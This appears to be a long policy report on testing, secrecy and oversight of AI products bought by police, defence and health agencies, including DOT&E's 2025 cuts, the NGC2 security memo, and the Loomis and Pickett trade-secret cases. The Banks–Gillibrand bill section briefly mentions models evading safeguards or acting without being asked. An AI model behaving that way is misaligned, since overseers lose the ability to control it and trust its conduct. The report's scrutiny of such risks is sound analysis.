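The sergeant's story in the sales material could mislead even if it were true, because with 80 boxes a day, a robbery will eventually happen in or near one. It may not be true. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), a Plainfield captain said he wasn't familiar with the robbery. The sergeant had also said that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes, but Plainfield officials insisted that they had never used the software to direct patrols. The city had paid $20,500 for the first year and agreed to $15,500 for the second, money the captain thought would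 have been better spent on a mentoring programme for young people.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023 without announcing a failure or, as far as anyone reported, giving refunds. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers, bought some of its intellectual property and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-planning product. SoundThinking says it didn't buy the code that made the predictions, so The Markup's results don't carry over to the product those customers now have.

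### Time saved and crimes solved

Vendors of newer products tend to advertise benefits, such as hours saved, instead of accuracy. Testing these claims requires comparing results with what would have happened without the product.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports from a camera's audio. When Axon launched it in 2024, it said officers in early trials were saving about an hour of paperwork a day. Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether it saved time in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers that same year, reported in *No Man's Hand*. Across 755 reports, some written with the AI and some without, they found no significant difference in how long the reports took. They had registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever comparison gave the most striking result.

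The trial covered a single department, and officers might get faster with practice. It also measured time, so it doesn't show whether the AI's drafts are more or less accurate than an officer's. But the random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a department's impression that paperwork has become quicker, because officers who volunteer for a new tool may already be faster writers and may try it first on simple cases.

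Flock Safety sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. In 2024 it published a study by its own employees claiming that police solve about 10% of reported crime in the US with its technology. An academic who had helped oversee the study later told the news site 404 Media that he had concerns about it, because police records of how officers used the cameras were too patchy. Even with perfect records, the claim could overstate the cameras' effect, because detectives who look up a suspect's car in Flock's system and later make an arrest might have made it anyway. A fairer test would introduce the cameras in some districts before others, ideally chosen at random, and compare how many crimes the police solve in each.

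### Why facial recognition has better tests

Facial recognition is just as controversial as these products, but buyers know far more about how well it works. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, has tested it repeatedly for years. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on a large collection of photographs that the developers can't see. NIST then publishes the results, naming each developer.

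NIST already knows which photographs show the same person, which gives it a big advantage over anyone testing a gunshot detector. It can resolve every result and count both false matches and missed matches, and it gives every developer the same cases. A police department could copy some of this for other products, for example by playing the same recordings of gunshots and fireworks to two rival systems before choosing between them.

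Large test sets also let NIST find differences in error rates between groups, which an overall average can hide. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if those people were Asian or African American than if they were white. But the algorithms varied a lot, and some of the most accurate had only small differences between groups. A buyer could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a better product.

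Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a live facial recognition system that police in London and South Wales use to look for wanted people in crowds. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the system's accuracy didn't differ significantly between ethnic groups at the setting the police normally used. At more permissive settings, the system made more false matches for Black people. A result like this applies only to the setting at which it was measured, and the police can change the setting later.

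A buyer can't learn from laboratory tests how officers will act on a match. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after detectives relied too heavily on a facial recognition match between a poor image from a shop's security camera and his driving licence photo.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera, which a laboratory test can't measure. Suppose the police scan 50,000 faces at a festival where two people are wanted, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000. Even if it identifies both wanted people, it will also produce about five false matches, so about five of its seven alerts will be wrong, although it was right about 99.99% of the faces. The police can measure the share of wrong alerts if they record every alert and what came of it, including when officers stopped the wrong person.

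## Who checks AI bought for defence?

Police departments mostly learn how well their AI works from outsiders such as auditors and journalists. The US military has its own independent checker, DOT&E, but that office lost most of its civilian staff in 2025, and the Pentagon buys much of its AI without DOT&E ever reviewing it.

### What DOT&E can demand

By the early 1980s, Congress suspected that the Pentagon was buying expensive weapons without knowing whether they would work in a war. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York was failing tests. In 1983 the Senate voted 91–5 to create the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) to the defence secretary. In 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, Congress added rules on live-fire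 testing, which measures how well vehicles and crews survive being hit.

Contractors test their own products during development, and the programme office then checks whether the product meets its specification. Operational testers assess whether the product would help ordinary troops in combat. For example, software that the Army requires to find at least 90% of the vehicles in drone footage might pass easily on clear footage with an engineer at the controls, then fail when a tired soldier uses it over a jammed network against an enemy who hides tanks under netting.

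Each military service has its own organisation to run operational tests. The Pentagon's office of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the plan before operational testing of a major programme begins, and it can send observers and demand the services' records. Its director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so a programme manager can't edit the findings.

The law requires DOT&E to report on a major weapon's tests before full production, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon that DOT&E has judged ineffective, although it may then have to explain the purchase to the lawmakers who control its budget. A CBS News report, *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, therefore slightly overstates DOT&E's power when it describes the office as having to sign off on a weapon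 before full production.

### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law didn't require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found redundant work that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million a year.

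News reports disagreed about how many people worked there before the cuts. CBS News counted 118 civilians, and others counted fewer. GAO later counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of posts fell to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026.

The recovery was uneven. GAO's breakdown by subject covers only 89 of the original posts. It lists 19 for land warfare before the cuts, four just afterwards and five in January 2026. The team that assesses cyber defences was nearly back to its original ten.

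Hegseth's memo also gave officials a week to end all contractor support. Much of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that supplied DOT&E with technical experts and managed its test data. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, said the cuts affected perhaps 250 testers in total.

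The public can now see less of DOT&E's work too. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. This worry is reasonable, since AI makes it easy to combine scattered facts, but the law already lets DOT&E keep sensitive findings in a classified report as long as it also writes a version fit for the public. POGO also found that many of the reports were still on the website in August for anyone who knew the address, so removing the links may have hindered the public more than foreign adversaries.

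### What GAO found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, said that they had to cover more programmes, including some in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare. When IDA's contract stopped, they also went about two months without access to test data.

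The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts don't account for the whole fall, since some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But DOT&E also decided that some programmes no longer needed oversight, and losing three quarters of its posts gave it an obvious reason to do so.

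Fast-track programmes may be a bigger gap. The Pentagon increasingly uses a route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps to produce a prototype or field a system within about five years. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of the roughly 110 under way, according to Military Times (2026). Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. The laws that define DOT&E's duties don't explicitly mention the route, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether they should.

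GAO found a higher risk of undocumented faults but did not identify a case in which the cuts had led to a faulty weapon reaching troops. It also relied partly on interviews with action officers, who might favour a larger office. But DOT&E itself has reported that it was too short of staff to observe one test in August 2025, when a military test organisation assessed the cyber defences of the Pentagon's Microsoft office software.

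Congress has tried to reverse some of the damage. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Congress also asked DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office hadn't done so by May 2026.

### The case for moving faster

The planned savings are about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon has proposed to spend in 2027, so the best argument for the cuts is speed. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops don't have to fight with outdated equipment.

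The argument for delivering equipment before testing is complete is stronger for AI than for tanks. A developer may replace a model before a year-long test of it is finished, and soldiers waiting for a useful tool are also at risk. Software is also cheaper than armour to correct after delivery. Zach Kramer of Anduril, a defence technology company, made this case in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), saying that the company would release its system and keep improving it instead of waiting for a perfect one.

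Some people who valued DOT&E also thought it had grown too large. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called its work useful but burdensome, and said its scope had expanded over the years and scaling it back might make sense. The Pentagon argued that the services could be trusted with more of the testing.

But fast delivery doesn't require fewer testers. An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, listed involving testers early as a practice that helps programmes deliver quickly, and found that Pentagon policies largely didn't require it. A team that releases software every month needs to find out what went wrong just as often. If DOT&E is too slow for this, the Pentagon could give it more software testers and let it approve smaller, more frequent tests. It is also risky to let the services judge their own programmes, because they are the buyers.

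### What DOT&E and CDAO test

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the office is still willing to report poor results. The office judged four of 11 systems (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The sample is small, though, and most of the underlying reports predate the cuts. In ten of its 28 evaluations that year, DOT&E couldn't fully assess a system because tests around early fielding hadn't produced enough data.

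The annual report covers AI in much less detail. It warns that measuring the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems requires more experts in software and data analysis. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) describes a similar warning in the previous year's report. DOT&E's cyber team carried out 17 assessments of special projects in fiscal year 2025, only one of them on AI. It also held three working groups on how to test AI and joined an exercise that set AI-enabled attackers against AI-enabled defenders. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't show commanders whether a particular product works.

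DOT&E's oversight list for September 2025 included the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, which will depend heavily on autonomy. It didn't name the target-finding programme Maven or the Army's new command system, NGC2.

DOT&E also plans to rely more on data from contractors' own tests, combined with government testing. This could save months, and a contractor often has far more data than a short field trial can produce. But a contractor could hand over only its better results, so DOT&E would need a full list of the contractor's tests and enough staff to check some of them.

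CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, does more hands-on testing. It develops testing tools that the services can use and has tried asking large groups of users to look for faults. In a pilot announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two tasks, summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible faults and biases. This resembles operational testing, since the testers were the kind of people who would use the product.

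However, CDAO also buys AI, including from the frontier companies it awarded contracts to in July 2025, so it can have reasons to want a purchase to succeed even if it tests the model thoroughly. It also doesn't have DOT&E's legal duty to report its findings to Congress.

### The NGC2 security memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so that they can share data and plan attacks faster. In July 2025, the Army gave a team led by Anduril an "other transaction" agreement worth about $100 million to build a prototype. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* (2025) lists six partners, including Palantir, Microsoft and the AI company Striveworks. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after the award.

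On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype's use on Army networks, signed an internal memo on its security. The memo found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Any authorised user could reach all the data, whether or not they needed it, and the system didn't log what users did. Several applications from other companies had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

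The memo became public in early October, and Palantir's shares fell 7.5% in a day. In a Reuters report carried by The Sunday Guardian, Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Even if Palantir's statement is true, NGC2 could still be unsafe, because a secure platform doesn't protect the Army from a flaw in another company's application or from a missing log.

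The Army said it had already mitigated the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work, according to the Particle.news summary *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

The Army then expanded the programme. In June 2026, it planned to connect two divisions by the end of the year, with Anduril in charge (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*). In October, Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army also awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

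In some ways the checks worked well. An official outside the development team examined an early prototype, wrote down what was wrong and got a quick response while the contract was still fairly small. This is what supporters of rapid development say should happen, and security holes are much less alarming in a prototype than in a finished product.

But the public learned about the faults from a leak, and the assurances that they had been fixed came from the Army and its suppliers, who all wanted the programme to continue. The memo also dealt only with security. An operational test is needed to show commanders whether the software's information is right and whether it leads to better decisions. With up to $1.8 billion at stake, about 18 times the prototype agreement, it would be worth having DOT&E or another independent tester answer those questions, in public as far as secrecy allows.

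### When a tester also sells AI

Scale AI, which became known for preparing training data for AI developers, has both designed tests for the Pentagon and sold it products. In February 2024, Scale announced that CDAO had chosen it to create a framework for testing language models for military use. Military staff were to help write and review questions and model answers, which is a good way to make a test realistic.

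Scale was already selling Donovan, a platform that lets military staff use language models to search and analyse documents, when it launched Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's Llama model, in November 2024. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI to help plan operations. Three months later, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale.

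There is no public evidence that Scale designed its framework to favour its own products. Scale had skills the Pentagon needed, and people who build AI models often know best how they fail. But a company in this position might be tempted to choose tasks that suit its own model and, if it also did the scoring, to score itself generously or a rival harshly. It could also learn the secret test questions, or details of competitors' models, and use them to win later contracts.

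A contractor that evaluates its own products, or a competitor's, can have what the US government calls an organisational conflict of interest. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required contracting officers to look for these conflicts before awarding a contract, and to avoid or reduce any that are significant. A contractor shouldn't do such evaluations without safeguards to keep it objective. Officials can bar the company from a later purchase, keep its testing staff apart from its sales staff or have someone else score the results. A senior official can also waive the rules if applying them would go against the government's interest.

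These rules have some gaps for AI. They generally don't apply to "other transaction" agreements, and they work best when the conflict is visible at the start. In February 2024, an official could have spotted the conflict involving Donovan, but not the ones involving Defense Llama, which appeared nine months later, or Meta's stake. Officials could require testers to report new products and investors, and could reassign the work if a conflict appears.

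The law on operational testing of major programmes is stricter. A contractor that helped develop or produce a system can't help set the criteria for judging it, and its employees can't take part in the test except in roles they would have in combat. The Pentagon could apply the same principle to language models without losing the help of companies like Scale. Those companies could suggest tasks and build testing software, while government staff wrote the final questions, kept them secret and did the scoring. The government would again need enough skilled testers.

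### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large AI contractors tell the Pentagon more about their risks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

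| What the company would report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| National security incidents, such as theft of model weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Significant vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour | Within seven days of finding that the issue is material |
| Confirmation that its earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also have to disclose who can access their models' weights and training, and whether models had evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. The Pentagon has good reasons to want this information, because an outsider who tests a model for a few weeks could easily miss rare behaviour that the developer has seen over months of use, and could hardly detect a theft from the developer's own network.

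But the bill relies on companies to report on themselves. The seven-day deadline starts only when the company finds the problem material, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. Regular certification should help, because executives may be reluctant to sign a statement that could later prove false. The Pentagon would still need a way to catch omissions, such as its own tests, inspections of company records or protection for employees who report problems.

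The $100 million threshold would spare small firms a lot of paperwork, but it could miss important suppliers. The nine companies that won the October awards for NGC2 applications will share $93.6 million, so none of them would reach the threshold through those awards alone, even though applications from outside companies were one of the prototype's weaknesses. Which suppliers are covered also depends on whether officials count a contract's maximum value or the money committed. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the two figures at first differed about a hundredfold.

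The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. If it passed, the Pentagon would then have six months to write the rules, and several of the models now in use might have been replaced by then.

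## How do contract secrecy and licence terms limit testing?

Outsiders can check what an AI company reports about its product only if they can use the product and share what they find. A licence can forbid a buyer from running tests, public-records law can let an agency withhold the results, and a trade-secret claim can stop a defendant from examining software that helped convict them. Secrecy is only part of the problem, though, because agencies often have no test results.

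### Licences that forbid testing

Software companies have restricted the publication of test results since the 1980s. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published a comparison of databases in 1983 in which Oracle's did badly, Oracle began forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other companies copied the term, which became known as a DeWitt clause. A customer bound by one can still test the product privately but needs the vendor's permission to publish the results, even to warn other buyers.

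New York's attorney general won a case against a similar clause in 2003. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had told customers not to publish reviews or test results without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive and barred the company from using it, but didn't outlaw such clauses in general.

Some AI licences ban testing. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a startup that offered a prominent law school an early licence for its generative AI platform on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, yet it nearly signed. The company dropped the restrictions after last-minute negotiations, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the restrictions may just have been part of its standard contract.

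If so, customers who didn't read the terms closely may have accepted the ban without either side thinking about it. This is especially likely when city employees sign up for a free tool and click "accept". Nobody seems to have counted how many government AI contracts contain such a ban.

OMB's 2025 memos give US federal agencies some protection by requiring their contracts to allow testing. But the memos don't cover cities or states, and a later administration could withdraw them.

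### Trade secrets and public records

A trade secret is information that a business keeps secret and that gives it an advantage over its competitors. Companies don't have to register trade secrets, so a vendor can claim almost anything is one until somebody challenges it. Source code usually qualifies, but an error rate is much less likely to.

Public-records laws usually make exceptions for business secrets. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, courts treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would cause "substantial competitive harm", but the Supreme Court struck down that test in 2019 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show "Substantial Competitive Harm"*, 2019).

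The case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money individual shops received from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (Department of Justice, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). The vote was 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). Justice Breyer, writing for the three who partly dissented, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

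Suppose a vendor gives a federal agency a report showing that its scanner misses half of all knives. Under the old test, to keep the report secret, the vendor would have had to explain how rivals could use that figure against it, and bad publicity alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Now it may only need to show that it keeps such reports private and that the agency promised to do the same. An agency could therefore decide before a purchase not to promise confidentiality for test results. The court didn't settle whether information can be confidential without such a promise.

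The ruling may have helped agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that wider protection could make companies more willing to share information with the government. The agency buying the scanner might then get a more candid report, but a school district considering the same scanner would not see it.

Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government, so an agency that runs its own test has a stronger case for publishing the results. Congress also amended the law in 2016 to stop agencies from withholding records unless they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and at least one federal court has applied this requirement to business information since the ruling.

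### What 42 records requests turned up

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested state and local public records laws by sending 42 requests to public agencies in 23 states. The requests concerned six algorithms, whose uses included predicting crime, assessing defendants before trial and screening reports of child abuse. They asked for the contracts and for documents about each algorithm's design and validation, to learn what policy choices it contained and whether it was useful and fair.

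Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm, including the weight given to each factor, and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. Some other agencies cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that many agencies' lack of records was a bigger obstacle than excessive secrecy claims. These agencies had never written down what they wanted the algorithm to achieve or checked whether it did, and vendors hadn't given them much information about its development.

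The study is eight years old, and it can't show exactly how many tests were missing, because an agency that says it has no records may not have searched thoroughly. But its main finding fits the GovAI Coalition's more recent fact sheets, in which 21 of 39 vendors gave no performance results. A records law only gives the public access to documents that exist, so a city that wants residents to be able to read a test of its housing chatbot has to run one or make the vendor run one.

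### Non-disclosure agreements with police

Some police departments have agreed to keep their technology secret even from judges. The best-documented example is the cell-site simulator, which locates phones by imitating a phone mast and doesn't rely on AI. Under a 2012 agreement with the FBI, the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, could not reveal details of its device in court without the FBI's permission. The FBI could also ask the office to seek dismissal of a case rather than reveal them. In 2016, a Maryland appeals court criticised a similar agreement in Baltimore for obstructing judges who had to decide whether a search was constitutional.

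The FBI argued that disclosure would help criminals learn to evade the device. But an agreement this broad also hides errors. A department that can't discuss a product can't warn a neighbouring department that it works badly, so the vendor's reputation suffers less than it should.

### The NHS contract with 417 blank pages

In November 2023, NHS England chose a group of companies led by Palantir to provide its Federated Data Platform. The platform connects data held in different places, for example to help hospitals schedule appointments (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). It isn't primarily an AI product, but the contract shows how little the public may learn about a large software purchase.

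NHS England published its data contract with Palantir in late December with 417 of the 586 pages blank, according to Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir's NHS data contract* (2024). Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) reported that the hidden parts included the section on protecting personal data and references to financial reports. It also reported that a spokesman blamed the redactions on the contract's size and complexity, commercial sensitivities and data security.

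Lawyers for the NHS later gave a different reason for the blank pages. Good Law Project's *NHS signed Palantir contract then carried on negotiating* quotes their letter of 26 February 2024, which said the pages were still "subject to commercial negotiation". This is more worrying than ordinary secrecy, because a buyer has the most power to insist on testing rights before it awards a contract.

Good Law Project, a campaign group, had begun legal action, and by the end of March NHS England had published a less redacted version of the contract. That version included terms on personal data, so at least some of the blank pages didn't need to stay secret. While most of the contract was blank, outsiders couldn't tell what performance it required or who could check it, though there is no evidence that the redactions hid a bad test result.

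Publishing documents also helps only if they are accurate. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHS England's paperwork did not disclose that Palantir staff can see identifiable patient data. According to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, a minister extended the contract in November 2026 to March 2029 while a new tender takes place. NHS England could publish the performance and testing terms at the start of that tender.

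### When a defendant asks to examine the software

Courts can order disclosures that a records request can't obtain, but they don't always do so. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to commit another crime by comparing them with others who have similar histories. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited this, along with other factors, when refusing him probation.

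In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his sentence rested on accurate information, because Northpointe, the maker of the COMPAS risk assessment tool, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal. The justices reasoned that he could see the scores, correct any errors in the 21 listed answers about his record, and argue that other evidence pointed to a lower risk. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

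This answers only part of Loomis's complaint, because a program can be given correct answers and still weigh them badly. The court partly recognised this problem when it ruled that COMPAS can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, and that reports containing its scores must warn judges about its limits. One required warning was that nobody had completed a study of its accuracy on people in Wisconsin. A judge who reads such a warning has reason to be careful, but still can't tell from it whether a particular score is too high or too low.

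Wisconsin, which chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, could have tested it without Northpointe's secrets by comparing people's scores with whether they went on to reoffend. New York had done such a study and judged the accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found that its general scale met the usual standard but its violence scale didn't.

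A New Jersey court was more sympathetic to a defendant in 2021. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City and found a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. The DNA on the revolver wasn't suitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors used TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that estimates how much better the DNA data fit the suspect than an unrelated person. The program linked Pickett to both items. The trial judge held a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use as evidence, and Cybergenetics' co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code.

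According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), Perlin pointed to more than 30 validation studies and publications, and said that anyone could try the TrueAllele software online. He warned that competitors could profit from the code, and estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that courts in other states had protected the code as a trade secret.

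Cybergenetics offered to let the defence's expert inspect its code, but only if he worked under video surveillance, took notes by hand and accepted an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The expert said that he couldn't review the code properly without running it, and doubted that anyone would accept the liability. The company later relaxed some of the terms but kept most.

The court sided with Pickett. It noted that Perlin or his colleagues had been involved in the validation studies, and that no outsider had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, said the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. The judges also described reviews that had found errors in other forensic software, including a breathalyser used in New Jersey and a New York City DNA program that had to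 be withdrawn.

Under this ruling, defendants must show a particular need to get access to the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is and how to protect the company's property. The court's solution was a protective order, under which the defence can examine the code but anyone who leaks it is punished. Civil courts have used such orders for years in lawsuits between rival companies.

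Prosecutors and software makers dispute some of the evidence the court relied on. The prosecutor's office asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that they had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The maker of STRmix, a rival DNA program, responded that some of the groups supporting Pickett had made incorrect statements about its software (STRmix, 2021). In a later case, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey argued that the sheer volume of tests on known samples was convincing on its own.

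Tests on known samples directly measure how often a DNA analysis program is wrong. But they could miss a fault that appears only in rare mixtures of DNA, and someone reading the code might find it. Reading the code would help less with a large language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. A defendant facing evidence from such a model would probably learn more by running new tests on it.

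The two rulings don't directly conflict. Pickett was challenging evidence before his trial, while Loomis was challenging his sentence, and the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. Still, it is odd that a defendant may have less access to the software when a judge is deciding how long to imprison him than before trial.

### What should stay secret

Vendors and governments have some good reasons for secrecy. Companies invest less in software that rivals can freely copy, and a published list of weaknesses can help an attacker. Test questions lose their value once vendors can train a model on them.

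These are reasons to hide particular details. They rarely justify hiding the overall result.

| Information | Good reason for secrecy | What a government could still share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code or model weights | Rivals could copy the product | Access for auditors and court experts who agree to keep it secret |
| Test questions | Vendors could train on them | The method, a few sample questions and the scores |
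| Specific weaknesses | Attackers could exploit them | Overall error rates for the public, with details for buyers in confidence |
| Error rates | Usually none | The full figures |

A city could publish that its chatbot answered 71% of Spanish questions correctly without revealing any of the questions. The vendor might lose sales, but it should if its product does badly. The main exceptions to publishing scores are in defence and policing, where even an overall score can help an opponent. There, the buyer could give the full results to legislators and other agencies in confidence.

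### Contract terms that restore testing rights

Buyers can avoid many of these problems by writing testing rights into the contract. Ho and colleagues point out that US federal purchasing rules already let agencies require a test of a new product before they commit to a full purchase. Contractors must also keep evidence that what they deliver meets the contract's quality requirements, and hand it over when required.

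For the housing chatbot, the contract could state that the city and any auditor it appoints may test the system at any time, using their own questions. It should name auditors because a licence that covers only the city's employees could exclude them. Auditors would also need a test account, a reasonable number of free queries and access to the system's logs. The contract should override the vendor's online terms, because otherwise someone who accepts those terms could reinstate a ban on testing.

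The city also needs the right to publish what it finds. A fair clause would give the vendor 30 days to correct factual errors and point out real trade secrets, but no veto. The report on Evolv's scanner went through at least 14 versions before publication, so the contract should set a deadline and let the city publish the vendor's objections alongside its own results.

A third term should require notice before the vendor changes the underlying model because, as the TrueAllele dispute shows, a study of one version may not apply to the next. In its March 2026 draft, GSA asked vendors to try to give 30 days for testing a new version. A city could also ask the vendor to keep the old version running during that time, so that it can put the same questions to both. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with testing afterwards.

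Vendors may charge more for these rights or refuse them. A refusal is worth taking seriously, although a small company might genuinely worry about legal costs. *Transparency's AI Problem*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that agencies weigh a vendor's commitment to openness alongside its price when they compare bids. A city may have little influence over a large AI company, but a state negotiating a contract that other states will adopt should have more.

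## Does a failed test matter once an agency depends on the supplier?

The right to test a system is useful only if the buyer can act on a bad result. Lock-in means that a buyer depends on its supplier in a way that makes switching much more expensive than it would have been before the contract. A locked-in agency may renew the contract even if it accepts that its system is faulty.

### How a buyer becomes dependent

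In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson described how bargaining changes once a buyer and seller commit to each other. Before awarding a contract, the buyer can play several competing vendors off against one another. Afterwards, the buyer spends money and effort on things that would be worth much less with any other vendor, so it ends up dealing with a single seller. The seller may also have invested heavily in that customer, in which case each depends on the other.

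A city that buys a housing chatbot would gradually come to depend on the vendor. It would store its benefit rules in the vendor's format and connect the chatbot to its case records. Its staff would learn which questions the chatbot gets wrong and how to word them better. Unless the contract gave the city the right to keep the chatbot's logs and the staff's corrections, a new vendor would have to start without them. Defence buyers also need suppliers with security clearances, which took Anthropic 18 months to get.

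Most of this is hard to avoid, because a tool that nobody uses and that connects to nothing isn't worth buying.

### What a bad result is worth

Suppose a test shows that an agency's AI system will cause $3 million of harm a year by wrongly refusing benefits. With four years left on the contract, keeping the system would cause $12 million of harm. A rival sells a system without the fault at the same price.

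With the same test result, the agency should change supplier if switching costs $0.5 million, but would lose less by keeping the faulty system if switching costs $20 million. At the higher cost, the test would have to show more than $5 million of harm a year to justify leaving, or more than $10 million a year if the contract had only two years left.

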